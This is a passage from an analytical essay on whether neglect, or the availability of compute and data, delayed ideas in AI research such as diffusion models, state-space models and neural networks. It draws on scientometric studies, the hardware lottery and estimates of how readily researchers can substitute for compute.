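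Extra researchers would have been least useful for work like MiniMax's 3,700 trials. A university group could have invented Mamba, but testing whether a mixed design still works at hundreds of billions of parameters required a company willing to spend most of its research budget on one uncertain idea.

### The wager and the question of take-off

Machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on the Transformer that comes due on 1 January 2027. Frankle wins if Transformer-like models still lead on most language benchmarks that day, according to the terms quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* That forecasting market once gave Frankle a 64% chance, and 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put the probability at 98% on a similar question, though neither figure is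 recent.

With less than a month to go, Frankle looks very likely to win. Rush needs a model that is not Transformer-like to lead on most tasks, and no purely recurrent model is near the top. A mixed model such as K3 might count for Rush under a strict reading of "Transformer-like", but K3 was behind the leading American models when it was released. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full designs of their best models, so a dispute over the wording is still possible.

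The bet is about replacing attention, which is a harder test than taking off, which requires only quick and wide adoption. Recurrent layers with a fixed-size state have taken off as components. After Mamba and the fast version of DeltaNet, several companies had made them the majority of layers in large models by 2026. State-space models have not taken off as a complete substitute for the Transformer.

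The idea that spread also differed somewhat from the one Kalman published in 1960. The layers in the newest models draw more on gates, scans and the delta rule than on HiPPO or control theory. If we count from the gated linear recurrences of 2016 and 2017, the idea lay dormant for six or seven years until Mamba, and about eight until the first very large model of this kind.

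## The argument that computers and data set the timetable

People who think that computers and data set the timetable argue that useful ideas are plentiful, that their usefulness becomes clear only once there is enough computing power and data, and that somebody then finds or revives them within a few years. Because they allow for this lag, they can accept that a doctoral student could have trained the 2020 diffusion model in 2015, and that a small Mamba could have been trained on the graphics cards of 2017.

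In the formula t₀ + 1/(rn), this means that the wait until t₀, the date of the last input, accounts for nearly all of a long dormancy. Once the inputs exist, each researcher's chance of success, r, is so high that even a small number of researchers, n, will probably succeed soon. Any neglect before t₀ results from the missing inputs and adds little delay.

### Discoveries made more than once

The oldest evidence that ideas are plentiful is that people often make the same discovery independently. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched biographies, letters and notebooks for examples between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have run the first electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric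 motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, hypothesizing that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so that a discovery made only once needs a special explanation (quoted in University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). This is hard to refute, because Merton could always reply that others would have made the discovery if they had not heard of it first. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) gives a more careful version, in which discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. A neglected idea does not meet the condition about attention, so this version gives no reason to expect its discovery.

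A list of repeated discoveries also can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count them and concludes that about 2 to 3% of papers report a discovery that someone else made independently. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in one database before publication, the figure is 2.9%. If somebody abandons a discovery and the chance that anyone else makes it is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years is 54 to 67%.

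Important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of an important discovery is 10%, Clancy's illustrative figure, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%, but the average wait is still about ten years. For the average wait before somebody revives an idea to be three years, the yearly chance has to be about one in three.

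Mathematics is a useful check on this argument because it needs so little equipment. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart, though neither side lacked the computers or data it needed. The American Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few researchers are looking for them. Diffusion models in 2016 fit that description well. At least three people found backpropagation between 1970 and 1982, which fits the claim that ideas are plentiful, but most researchers ignored it until 1986.

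### Why small tests can mislead

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, stated the threshold premise in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could produce only "a very, very small demonstration that did not convince anyone", so the bottleneck was compute. Sutskever was at school for most of that decade, so this is a later judgement rather than a memory. His account fits the history of neural networks, whose good results on small images did not persuade the wider field.

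Sutskever did not extend the claim to later years. He pointed out that AlexNet needed two GPUs and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. He thinks that companies now outnumber ideas. He runs a company with much less money than its largest rivals, so he has a reason to believe that testing an idea does not take the biggest computers. But convincing others to use a method can take far more compute than inventing it. Sutskever agreed when Patel said that the Transformer became famous only as people confirmed its results with more and more compute.

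Sutton (2019) explains in *The Bitter Lesson* why small tests tend to favour other methods. Researchers can get better results quickly by building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. But over a slightly longer period, computing gets much cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake the specialised ones. His examples include chess, where the winning program of 1997 relied on massive search, and Go, where the same thing happened about 20 years later.

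gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, describes the result as an "epistemic trap". General methods do worst while computers are small, so they attract little research, and the lack of research makes them look even less useful.

Suppose a general method starts with 50% more error than a specialised one, but every tenfold increase in compute cuts the general method's error by 20% and the specialised method's by 10%.

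| Compute, relative to the start | Specialised method's error | General method's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The general method starts to outperform the specialised one at about 2,800 times the original compute. If computers double in speed every two years, that takes 23 years, and until then the specialised method does better in every fair comparison. The lack of computing power therefore causes the neglect, as the argument claims.

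In the same example, though, neglect also affects when the general method takes the lead. If research removed a fifth of that method's error at every scale, it would take the lead after 10 years instead of 23. If the specialised method got that improvement instead, the general one would need more than 35 years. So even a method that wins only at large scale may take the lead much earlier if more people work on it, provided they can find the improvements on small machines.

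gwern doubts that they could have done so for neural networks, and writes that no alternate history brings deep learning decades ahead of schedule. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive prototypes on older supercomputers, but finding those techniques took many failed runs, which nobody could afford until hardware was cheap. The cost of training AlexNet in 1997 supports this, but the rule for initial weights does not, because it was so cheap to check.

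Chess is a partial counterexample. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke tested how well modern chess programs would play on old computers. gwern quotes the finding that an ordinary desktop computer running today's algorithms would have beaten the world champion in 1994, three years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with special hardware. Better algorithms could therefore have replaced a great deal of hardware, but programmers refined the modern algorithms by testing them on much faster machines.

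### How much progress depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the advantage of new methods changes with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

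*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 over roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023.

| Change | Reduction in compute at 2023 levels |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to an early Transformer recipe | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
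| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times |

The changes in the first two rows help more as compute grows. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and these two changes make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the improvement over the whole period may be only about twentyfold, less than chips improved in ten years. On these figures, only people who also had much larger computers could get most of the benefit of a decade's ideas.

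A small test would have shown the Transformer's advantage, though it would have understated it. The Transformer was ahead of the LSTM even at about 10^15 operations, although later refinements account for part of that lead. A 1997 office computer could have performed 10^15 operations in about 11 months, so ten of them could have trained one model of each kind in about ten weeks if the work had divided evenly. Someone who had thought of the Transformer in 1997 could therefore have seen that it was promising.

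Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods perform worse than others at small scale but better at large scale, though they found no such method. Neural networks come closer to this pattern, since support vector machines matched them on small datasets but fell behind on large ones.

Their largest figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that they extend the trends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so a small error in a slope would greatly change the result.

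Unequal effort may have affected the slopes too. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. The field took many years to find good settings for Transformers. Neglect could therefore explain some of the LSTM's apparent weakness at large scale, and the progress of recurrent models after 2020 makes this more plausible.

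### How soon breakthroughs follow their data

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-known advances. His Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives the following cases.

| Advance | Algorithm | Years since algorithm | Dataset | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
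| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| IBM's Watson at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| GoogLeNet at image recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
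| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | More than fifty Atari games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that datasets may have been the limiting factor. The algorithms had been published years earlier, and researchers put them to use soon after a good dataset became available.

The difference depends heavily on how he chose the dates. He dates each dataset from the version the system used, but each algorithm from its first proposal, even though five of the six systems used a later variant. GoogLeNet's own design was new in 2014, and DeepMind's form of Q-learning first appeared in 2013. Using those dates cuts the average age of the algorithms from 18.2 years to 10.5, and dating the other variants the same way would lower it further. Dating the data from its first appearance would raise Watson's lag from one year to ten for Wikipedia and to forty for Project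 Gutenberg, a collection of free books.

The dataset probably didn't hold back Deep Blue, since Sutton writes that learning played no big role in that program. Its team designed special chips for it, and if the table had a column for hardware, the lags there might be as short as those for data. Without that column, we can't use the table to separate the effects of data and hardware.

A breakthrough may also come soon after a dataset because both follow from growing interest in the same problem. People usually build a dataset because they want to solve a problem. Researchers could have turned the Atari games of the late 1970s and 1980s into a test for learning programs long before 2013. Wissner-Gross himself complains that attention, money and promotions went to algorithms more than to datasets. If he is right, researchers neglected datasets, and the breakthroughs would have come sooner if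 more people had worked on building datasets.

He also predicted that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for a machine to pass standardised examinations within a few years, given the right data. Language models did so by 2023, but data alone had not been enough. They used the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, and the compute used for notable models had grown about fourfold a year, or roughly 20,000-fold over seven years.

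The researcher Jack Morris makes a similar claim about more recent work in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025). He matches four breakthroughs to four sources of data. Deep networks learned from ImageNet, and Transformers learned from text on the web. Chatbots then learned from people's ratings of their answers, and reasoning models learned from verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that without the Transformer, people might have trained LSTMs or state-space models on web text.

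Morris dates each data source from its first use at scale, but most of them were available much earlier. Google already had 1.8 trillion tokens of text in 2005, twelve years before the Transformer. Compilers, which can check code, have existed since the 1950s, and people could always have rated answers. Researchers lacked a model good enough to learn from these sources. If a model solves one problem in a million, a verifier rejects almost all its answers, leaving almost none to reward in training. The last two breakthroughs therefore depended more on large pretrained models, and the compute needed to train them, than on new data.

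Morris's best evidence comes from a group that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it matched a Transformer trained on the same text. But that year of adjustments also shows how much work an unpopular design may need to become competitive.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test from September 2026. Patel and a colleague, Han, took one model recipe and one text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different pairings of recipe and text. With 10^19 FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The comparison starts after the Transformer was introduced, so it leaves out the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Patel and Han add that carefully selecting text may matter less for large models,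 and that better recipes helped mainly by keeping large training runs from failing.

Most of the collections came from the same public archive of web pages, and the later ones used better filters. The advantage of 12 therefore came largely from techniques for choosing text, which researchers found by experiment. These techniques are closer to enabling tricks than to inputs, and a larger group of researchers might have found them sooner.

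The claim that somebody revives an idea within a few years is also vague. In *Timing Technology*, an essay on inventions that came too early, gwern quotes Palmer Luckey on one that he thinks came late. Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, believes that someone could have built its Rift headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but that nobody was paying attention. Oculus began selling development versions about five years later. Someone who thinks computers and data set the timetable could call that a normal lag, but diffusion models were dormant for only five years in total. If the claim allows lags that long, it can't rule out neglect as their cause.

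### The hardware lottery

The argument assumes that research priorities don't affect when computers and data become available. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives reasons to doubt this. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

For decades, neural networks lacked suitable hardware. Researchers knew by the early 1980s that ordinary processors were poorly suited to them, and several groups built parallel machines. The best known, the Connection Machine of 1985, suited logic programs better than neural networks, and its maker went bankrupt after its initial government funding ran out. Chips made for neural networks in the 1990s did not last either, because every new version needed expensive custom manufacturing and no consumer market existed to pay for it.

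Ordinary processors were also improving too fast for special chips to stay ahead. If their speed doubled every two years, a special chip that started ten times faster would lose its lead in less than seven years, and Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years. Recent chips have cost $30 million to $80 million each to develop. Chips were cheaper to design around 1990, but DARPA's entire programme for neural networks had only $33 million. A few hundred more researchers could not have supplied the demand that came from millions of people buying graphics cards to play games.

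They might have used those cards sooner, though. Hooker cites work on running neural networks on GPUs from 2004, eight years before AlexNet. In 2012 a team at Google still used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Google had plenty of money and skilled engineers, so the first team's choice suggests that even well-equipped researchers could overlook hardware that was already on sale.

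Since then, the success of neural networks has changed how chips are designed. Manufacturers want a use that will last more than three years, so they build for matrix multiplication, which today's popular networks need. Hooker's example of an idea this has held back is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from different angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Capsule networks may simply be worse than their rivals, though, and Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have done with different hardware.

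If hardware holds back a less popular idea, waiting for faster computers may not help, because each new generation suits the popular methods better. Software can sometimes solve the problem without new hardware, as Gu and Dao's fast scan for Mamba did on existing GPUs.

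## Whether extra researchers would have chosen the right neglected idea

Extra researchers could have shortened a dormancy only if some of them had chosen the right idea and others had believed their results. People often confuse three scenarios. In the first, the field has more researchers overall, and they choose topics as researchers usually do. In the second, the newcomers spread themselves evenly over the unpopular ideas. In the third, they all work on the idea that later succeeded, which only someone with hindsight could have arranged.

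Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 800 work on popular methods and the other 200 work on twenty unpopular ideas, with ten people on each. One of the twenty will eventually succeed, and its ten researchers would take five years on average. If all the inputs exist and people's chances of success add, the expected wait is 50/n years with n people working on that idea. The table shows what happens when 200 more researchers join the field.

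| Where the 200 newcomers go | People on the winning idea | Expected wait (years) | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to existing numbers | 12 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Evenly over the twenty unpopular ideas | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All to the winning idea | 210 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

With hindsight, the newcomers save almost six times as much time as they do by following the existing pattern.

### Unpopular ideas that did not take off

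Neural networks, diffusion models and state-space models are poor guides to the value of neglected ideas in general, because people remember them for succeeding. gwern makes the same point about technology companies, whose eventual success looks inevitable because people forget the predecessors that failed. Someone looking for a neglected way to generate images in 2016 could have picked diffusion, but could just as easily have picked generative moment matching networks, another 2015 method, which never took off.

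Capsule networks are a useful comparison because they had plenty of support. Hinton and two colleagues introduced the first working version in 2017. A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length gives the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction describes that object or part's position, size and angle. Each capsule predicts the outputs of capsules in the next layer. If the capsules for a nose and a mouth predict the same face, the network strengthens their links to the face capsule.

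This design matched the best results on MNIST with fewer parameters than a convolutional network, and many groups began to work on it. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report that the best capsule network classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 91% for the best Transformer. To find out why, they trained 121 versions on small images. In one version with 16 capsules per layer, fewer than six in the fourth layer were still active after training. On average, each capsule in the second and third layers sent its output to fewer than two of 16 possible targets, so the links hardly depended on the image.

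Slow hardware, which Hooker blamed for holding capsule networks back, would not explain these faults. Mitterreiter and colleagues trace the dead capsules to a vanishing gradient. Researchers overcame that problem in ordinary deep networks, so they may still find a fix for capsules. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) notes that capsules remain the best method on small tests with unfamiliar viewpoints, and researchers were still publishing new versions in 2025, such as *MSPCaps* (2025). But capsules did not become widely used, despite several years of attention from many groups.

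Spiking networks have a better chance. Their neurons add up input over time and send a pulse only when the total crosses a threshold, so a suitable chip uses almost no energy while nothing happens. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) converted versions of GPT-2 to spiking networks and found that performance became unacceptable above 300 million parameters. By May 2026, *BiSpikCLM* (2026) had reached 1.3 billion parameters with over 93% of the accuracy of ordinary networks. At 125 million parameters, the spiking model needed an estimated 9 millijoules per example and the ordinary one 126. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes an earlier pair of models, with 7 and 76 billion parameters, whose training started from existing language models.

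Spiking networks have so far found only niche uses, and their energy savings are mostly theoretical. BiSpikCLM's figures come from a simulated chip, and *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) says that spiking networks often use more energy than ordinary ones on standard GPUs. BrainChip, which makes chips for spiking networks, says it is shipping them in production quantities for defence and wearable devices. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* says such chips are unlikely to replace GPUs in data centres.

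Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, keeps a population of computer programs and repeatedly discards the worst, then alters and combines the rest. It is still used to find formulas that fit data, but it never became a leading way to build AI systems. The basic loop returned in systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), in which language models propose the changes to the programs. If that counts as a revival, it depended on language models, which extra researchers working on genetic programming could not have supplied.

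| Idea | Researchers' interest | Standing in 2026 | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | High after 2017 | Good on small images; no take-off | Faults in the design, perhaps a missing trick |
| Spiking networks | Steady, among specialists | Small low-power devices; experimental language models | Suitable chips and training methods |
| Genetic programming | High in the 1990s | Formula-finding; a related loop in AI coding systems | Random changes rarely improve a large program |

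These three cases can't be used to estimate how often neglected ideas succeed, because they were picked as ideas that hadn't taken off. They could still succeed, since a similar list drawn up in 2005 would have included neural networks.

### The cost of each success

A fair estimate of how often ideas succeed requires a list of ideas made before anyone knew the results. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) comes close to providing one, with counts of topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, only 30 had at least three times as many in one of the next three years. Tripling was not especially hard, since the total number of papers more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

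Khanbayov and Kurban then tested whether early signs could have identified those 30 topics. Using only data up to 2021, they set thresholds for four signs: a topic had to be new, fast-growing, present at three or more conferences, and neither tiny nor already huge. 71 topics met all four thresholds, and 19 of them tripled, which raised the success rate from 13.5% to 27%. The other 52 did not triple, including federated learning and contrastive learning, which grew and then levelled off.

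These signs would not help find a dormant idea, because they require recent growth and exclude older topics. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, grew more than fourfold, but the method missed it because the topic already appeared in papers before 2020.

Suppose that one neglected idea in twenty pays off and that a proper test of each takes 30 person-years. A success then costs 20 × 30 = 600 person-years on average, although someone with hindsight would need only 30. The cost depends heavily on the odds:

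| Ideas that pay off | Person-years per success | Time for 100 researchers (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 600 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 300 |

The last row is not absurd if the list includes every ignored paper. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, a publication with few or no citations in its first five years has about one chance in a thousand of becoming a Sleeping Beauty. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) applied a stricter test to 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited for five years. Over the next two years, 52 of these papers, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year. But most ignored papers don't propose a new method, so a specialist who chose twenty serious ideas would have much better odds.

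If one neglected idea in twenty succeeded, a hundred extra researchers would need about six years per success, which is longer than diffusion models lay dormant. They would need about three years on average if they tested the ideas one after another, stopped at the first success, and could divide the work of each test perfectly among themselves.

The calculation also assumes that good ideas always pass their tests. If half of them fail because computers are too slow or a necessary technique is missing, the work required doubles to 1,200 person-years. A team that tested deep networks on photographs in 1995 would almost certainly have rejected them.

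### Where newcomers go

Thirty person-years is most of one person's career. If an unpopular idea has a one in twenty chance of working, someone who spends a career on it has a 95% chance of failing, even if society would gain from the attempt. OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* describes this as a problem of collective choice, because each researcher has good reason to work on the dominant method even when the field would benefit from more variety. A popular method also attracts software, data and trained people, which make it even more attractive.

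In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to study what happens to attention as fields grow. They compared years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, while the share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

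Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge new work by its connection to famous work, so authors stay close to it. New ideas also compete with one another for attention, and none gets enough to spread gradually.

They also measured disruption, which is positive if later papers tend to cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. The table gives their estimated shares and the number of papers these imply.

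| Papers a year in the field | Disruptive | Number | In the top 5% for disruption | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Although the share of highly disruptive papers falls steeply as a field grows, a field with a hundred times as many papers still produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. That is somewhat fewer than the ten times implied by the square-root rule of Nunn and colleagues. On these figures, growth reduces progress per paper but doesn't stop progress. Chu and Evans found that field size had an effect even after accounting for time, but they can't rule out other causes, such as fields settling on a productive approach as they mature.

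A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the argument plausible except for tools that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning. The exception matters here because all three dormant ideas were methods that others could run themselves.

For AI research in particular, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, started with 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI. A program sorted the abstracts into several hundred topics by finding words that occur together. The team then measured variety in three ways, one of which is the Rao-Stirling index:

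D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are two topics' shares of the papers, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the topics, and the sum covers every pair in both orders. Two topics at a distance of 1 score 0.5 if they have equal shares, but 0.18 if one has 90% of the papers.

This index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, even though 60% of the AI papers appeared after 2018. So by this measure the newcomers made the field neither more varied nor much narrower. Topics typical of neural and evolutionary computing, the category that includes genetic programming, lost share during the 2010s.

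Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations and found that companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities on most versions of the measures. Google, Microsoft, MIT and Stanford were among the narrowest after adjusting for the number of papers, although the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain. Extra researchers would probably have wanted to work at these organisations.

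The same comparison also supports the opposite view, since organisations with more papers covered a wider range of topics on every version of the measures. A larger field can support more specialists even if its variety stays the same. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied published 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic with a steady 0.1% share would have grown from about two papers to about twenty, and would still have reached about ten if its share had halved. By their count, state-space models went from three papers in 2023 to 42 in 2025.

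Some specialisms stop growing even while the field grows, though. Khanbayov and Kurban found that several older language topics, such as working out which words refer to the same person, levelled off or shrank in absolute numbers. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that the five fastest-declining topics between 2019 and 2024 were all in core machine learning, including classical methods of statistical inference. Unfashionable methods may also decline at the leading venues before they decline elsewhere, as *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found for traditional machine learning during the rise of deep learning.

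AI tools may also affect the choice of topic. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. To find papers that used AI, they trained a language model, which identified 310,957. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations.

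Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest point. This distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI work were 22% less likely to cite one another. The availability of data seemed to explain much of the narrowing of topics, since AI helps most where data are plentiful.

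The narrowing is small, and scientists who choose AI may have preferred data-rich topics anyway. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Their study leaves out computer science and mostly covers years before language models. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found no change in the variety of topics in physics and mathematics after 2022. Variety fell in the health and life sciences, but partly because papers had adopted a more uniform format.

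On this evidence, extra researchers would have behaved roughly as in the first row of the opening table. Some would have chosen the right idea, but probably no larger a share than in the existing field. gwern argues that a field needs some people to make choices that look bad for their careers, because even an informed strategy can't reliably beat random exploration that gradually shifts towards whatever works. An institution that wanted the second row would have had to fund it deliberately.

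### Good work that nobody notices

Someone may find the right idea and still fail to interest others, as Werbos did in the 1970s. Ke and colleagues calculate a score by comparing a paper's yearly citations with a straight line up to their peak. They date the paper's awakening to the year when its citation curve is farthest from that line. If a paper has no citations until it receives ten in its tenth year, they date its awakening to year nine, just before the jump.

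The highest-scoring paper, on how substances in solution stick to surfaces, appeared in 1906, but its citations only began to rise sharply in 2002. The second, from 1958, describes a way to make graphite oxide. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that chemists can make from graphite oxide. If more chemists had read the paper in 1970, they would have had much less use for it.

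Among the thousand highest-scoring papers, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Ke and colleagues suggest that neglected papers often begin to attract citations when researchers in another field find a use for them. A 1977 study of a social network went almost unnoticed for about thirty years, until researchers studying networks of all kinds began using it as a test case. If this is typical, more people in the original field would have helped less than a few people who read widely. The 2020 diffusion model, which drew on two separate lines of work, is a small example.

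However, the scores exaggerate how often scientists overlook a good idea. One reason is that an idea can be widely used while its original paper is rarely cited. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way to summarise data with fewer numbers, counts as neglected until 2002 by this measure, but statisticians had used the technique for decades after learning it from later papers and textbooks. The number of papers published each year has also grown hugely, so an old paper that gets a constant share of citations gets more of them each year, which makes its early years look more neglected than they were.

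It seems harder for an idea to gain recognition gradually in a large field. Chu and Evans estimate that, among papers published in 1980, those that eventually reached the most-cited 0.1% took a median of nine years to get there in fields with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in fields with 100,000. An idea in a crowded field has to impress people almost at once, as the 2020 diffusion paper did, unlike the 2015 one.

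### Better tests instead of more people

A short first test could reduce the work needed for each success more than extra people would. Suppose a trial takes three person-years and passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. For twenty ideas with one winner, the trials take 60 person-years. An average of 4.6 ideas then go on to the full test, which takes 30 person-years each, or another 138. Because the trial screens out one winner in five, each success takes 198/0.8, or about 250 person-years, compared with 600 if all twenty ideas get the full test.

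But if the trial passes good and bad ideas at the same 20% rate, the total required rises to 900. Early results on small problems can mislead in this way, as they did for neural networks. Small trials would have worked much better for diffusion models and state-space models, whose main improvements were visible on small images and synthetic copying tasks.

For neural networks, a large labelled image collection a few years earlier would probably have helped more than another hundred researchers with the old datasets, because it would have shown which method improved with more data. Larger trial runs would have helped too, but in the 1990s they needed machines that hardly anyone could use. For diffusion models, having FID or a similar measure of image quality in 2015 would have helped at little cost. Recurrent models needed a test on long sequences and funding for people who could write fast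 GPU programs.

The OECD essay recommends similar remedies: public computing and data for universities, funders who tolerate failure, and benchmarks that reveal the dominant method's weaknesses, such as its energy use. It also concedes that concentrating on one method may save effort that would be wasted on dead ends. Spiking networks would suit such a benchmark, because their main advantage is low energy use, which the language-model studies described here only estimate. Researchers could run the same task on a spiking chip and a GPU and measure the electricity each uses, which would take much less work than another thirty person-years of new designs.

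## What research by AI systems shows about adding researchers

In 2026 AI systems added research effort to mathematics and machine learning faster than companies could add computing power. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on the effect of neglect, but it is imperfect because the AI systems were becoming both more numerous and better at research.

### How far researchers can replace computing power

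The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the parameter in Forethought's formula. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce computing power, perhaps by designing smaller or better-chosen experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps the pace of progress, however many researchers there are. A cap of 32 times today's pace corresponds to σ = 0.83, and a cap of twice today's pace to σ = 0.5.

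Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company bought the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wanted to do. In that case

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is the compute used for research, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. With σ = 2, a company would use four times as much compute per person whenever wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

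Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at σ = 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other.

Their second model counts large experiments instead of operations. As a company's best model grows, realistic experiments grow too, so the same compute is enough for fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research compute by the compute used for training. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

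The data are too limited to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments is therefore constant in their data, and experiments per person vary only because staff numbers do. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

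Each model may be right for different ideas. Experiments that used little compute were enough to show the value of the simplified diffusion loss and of selection in Mamba, but MiniMax had to train a very large model to test its mix of attention layers at full scale.

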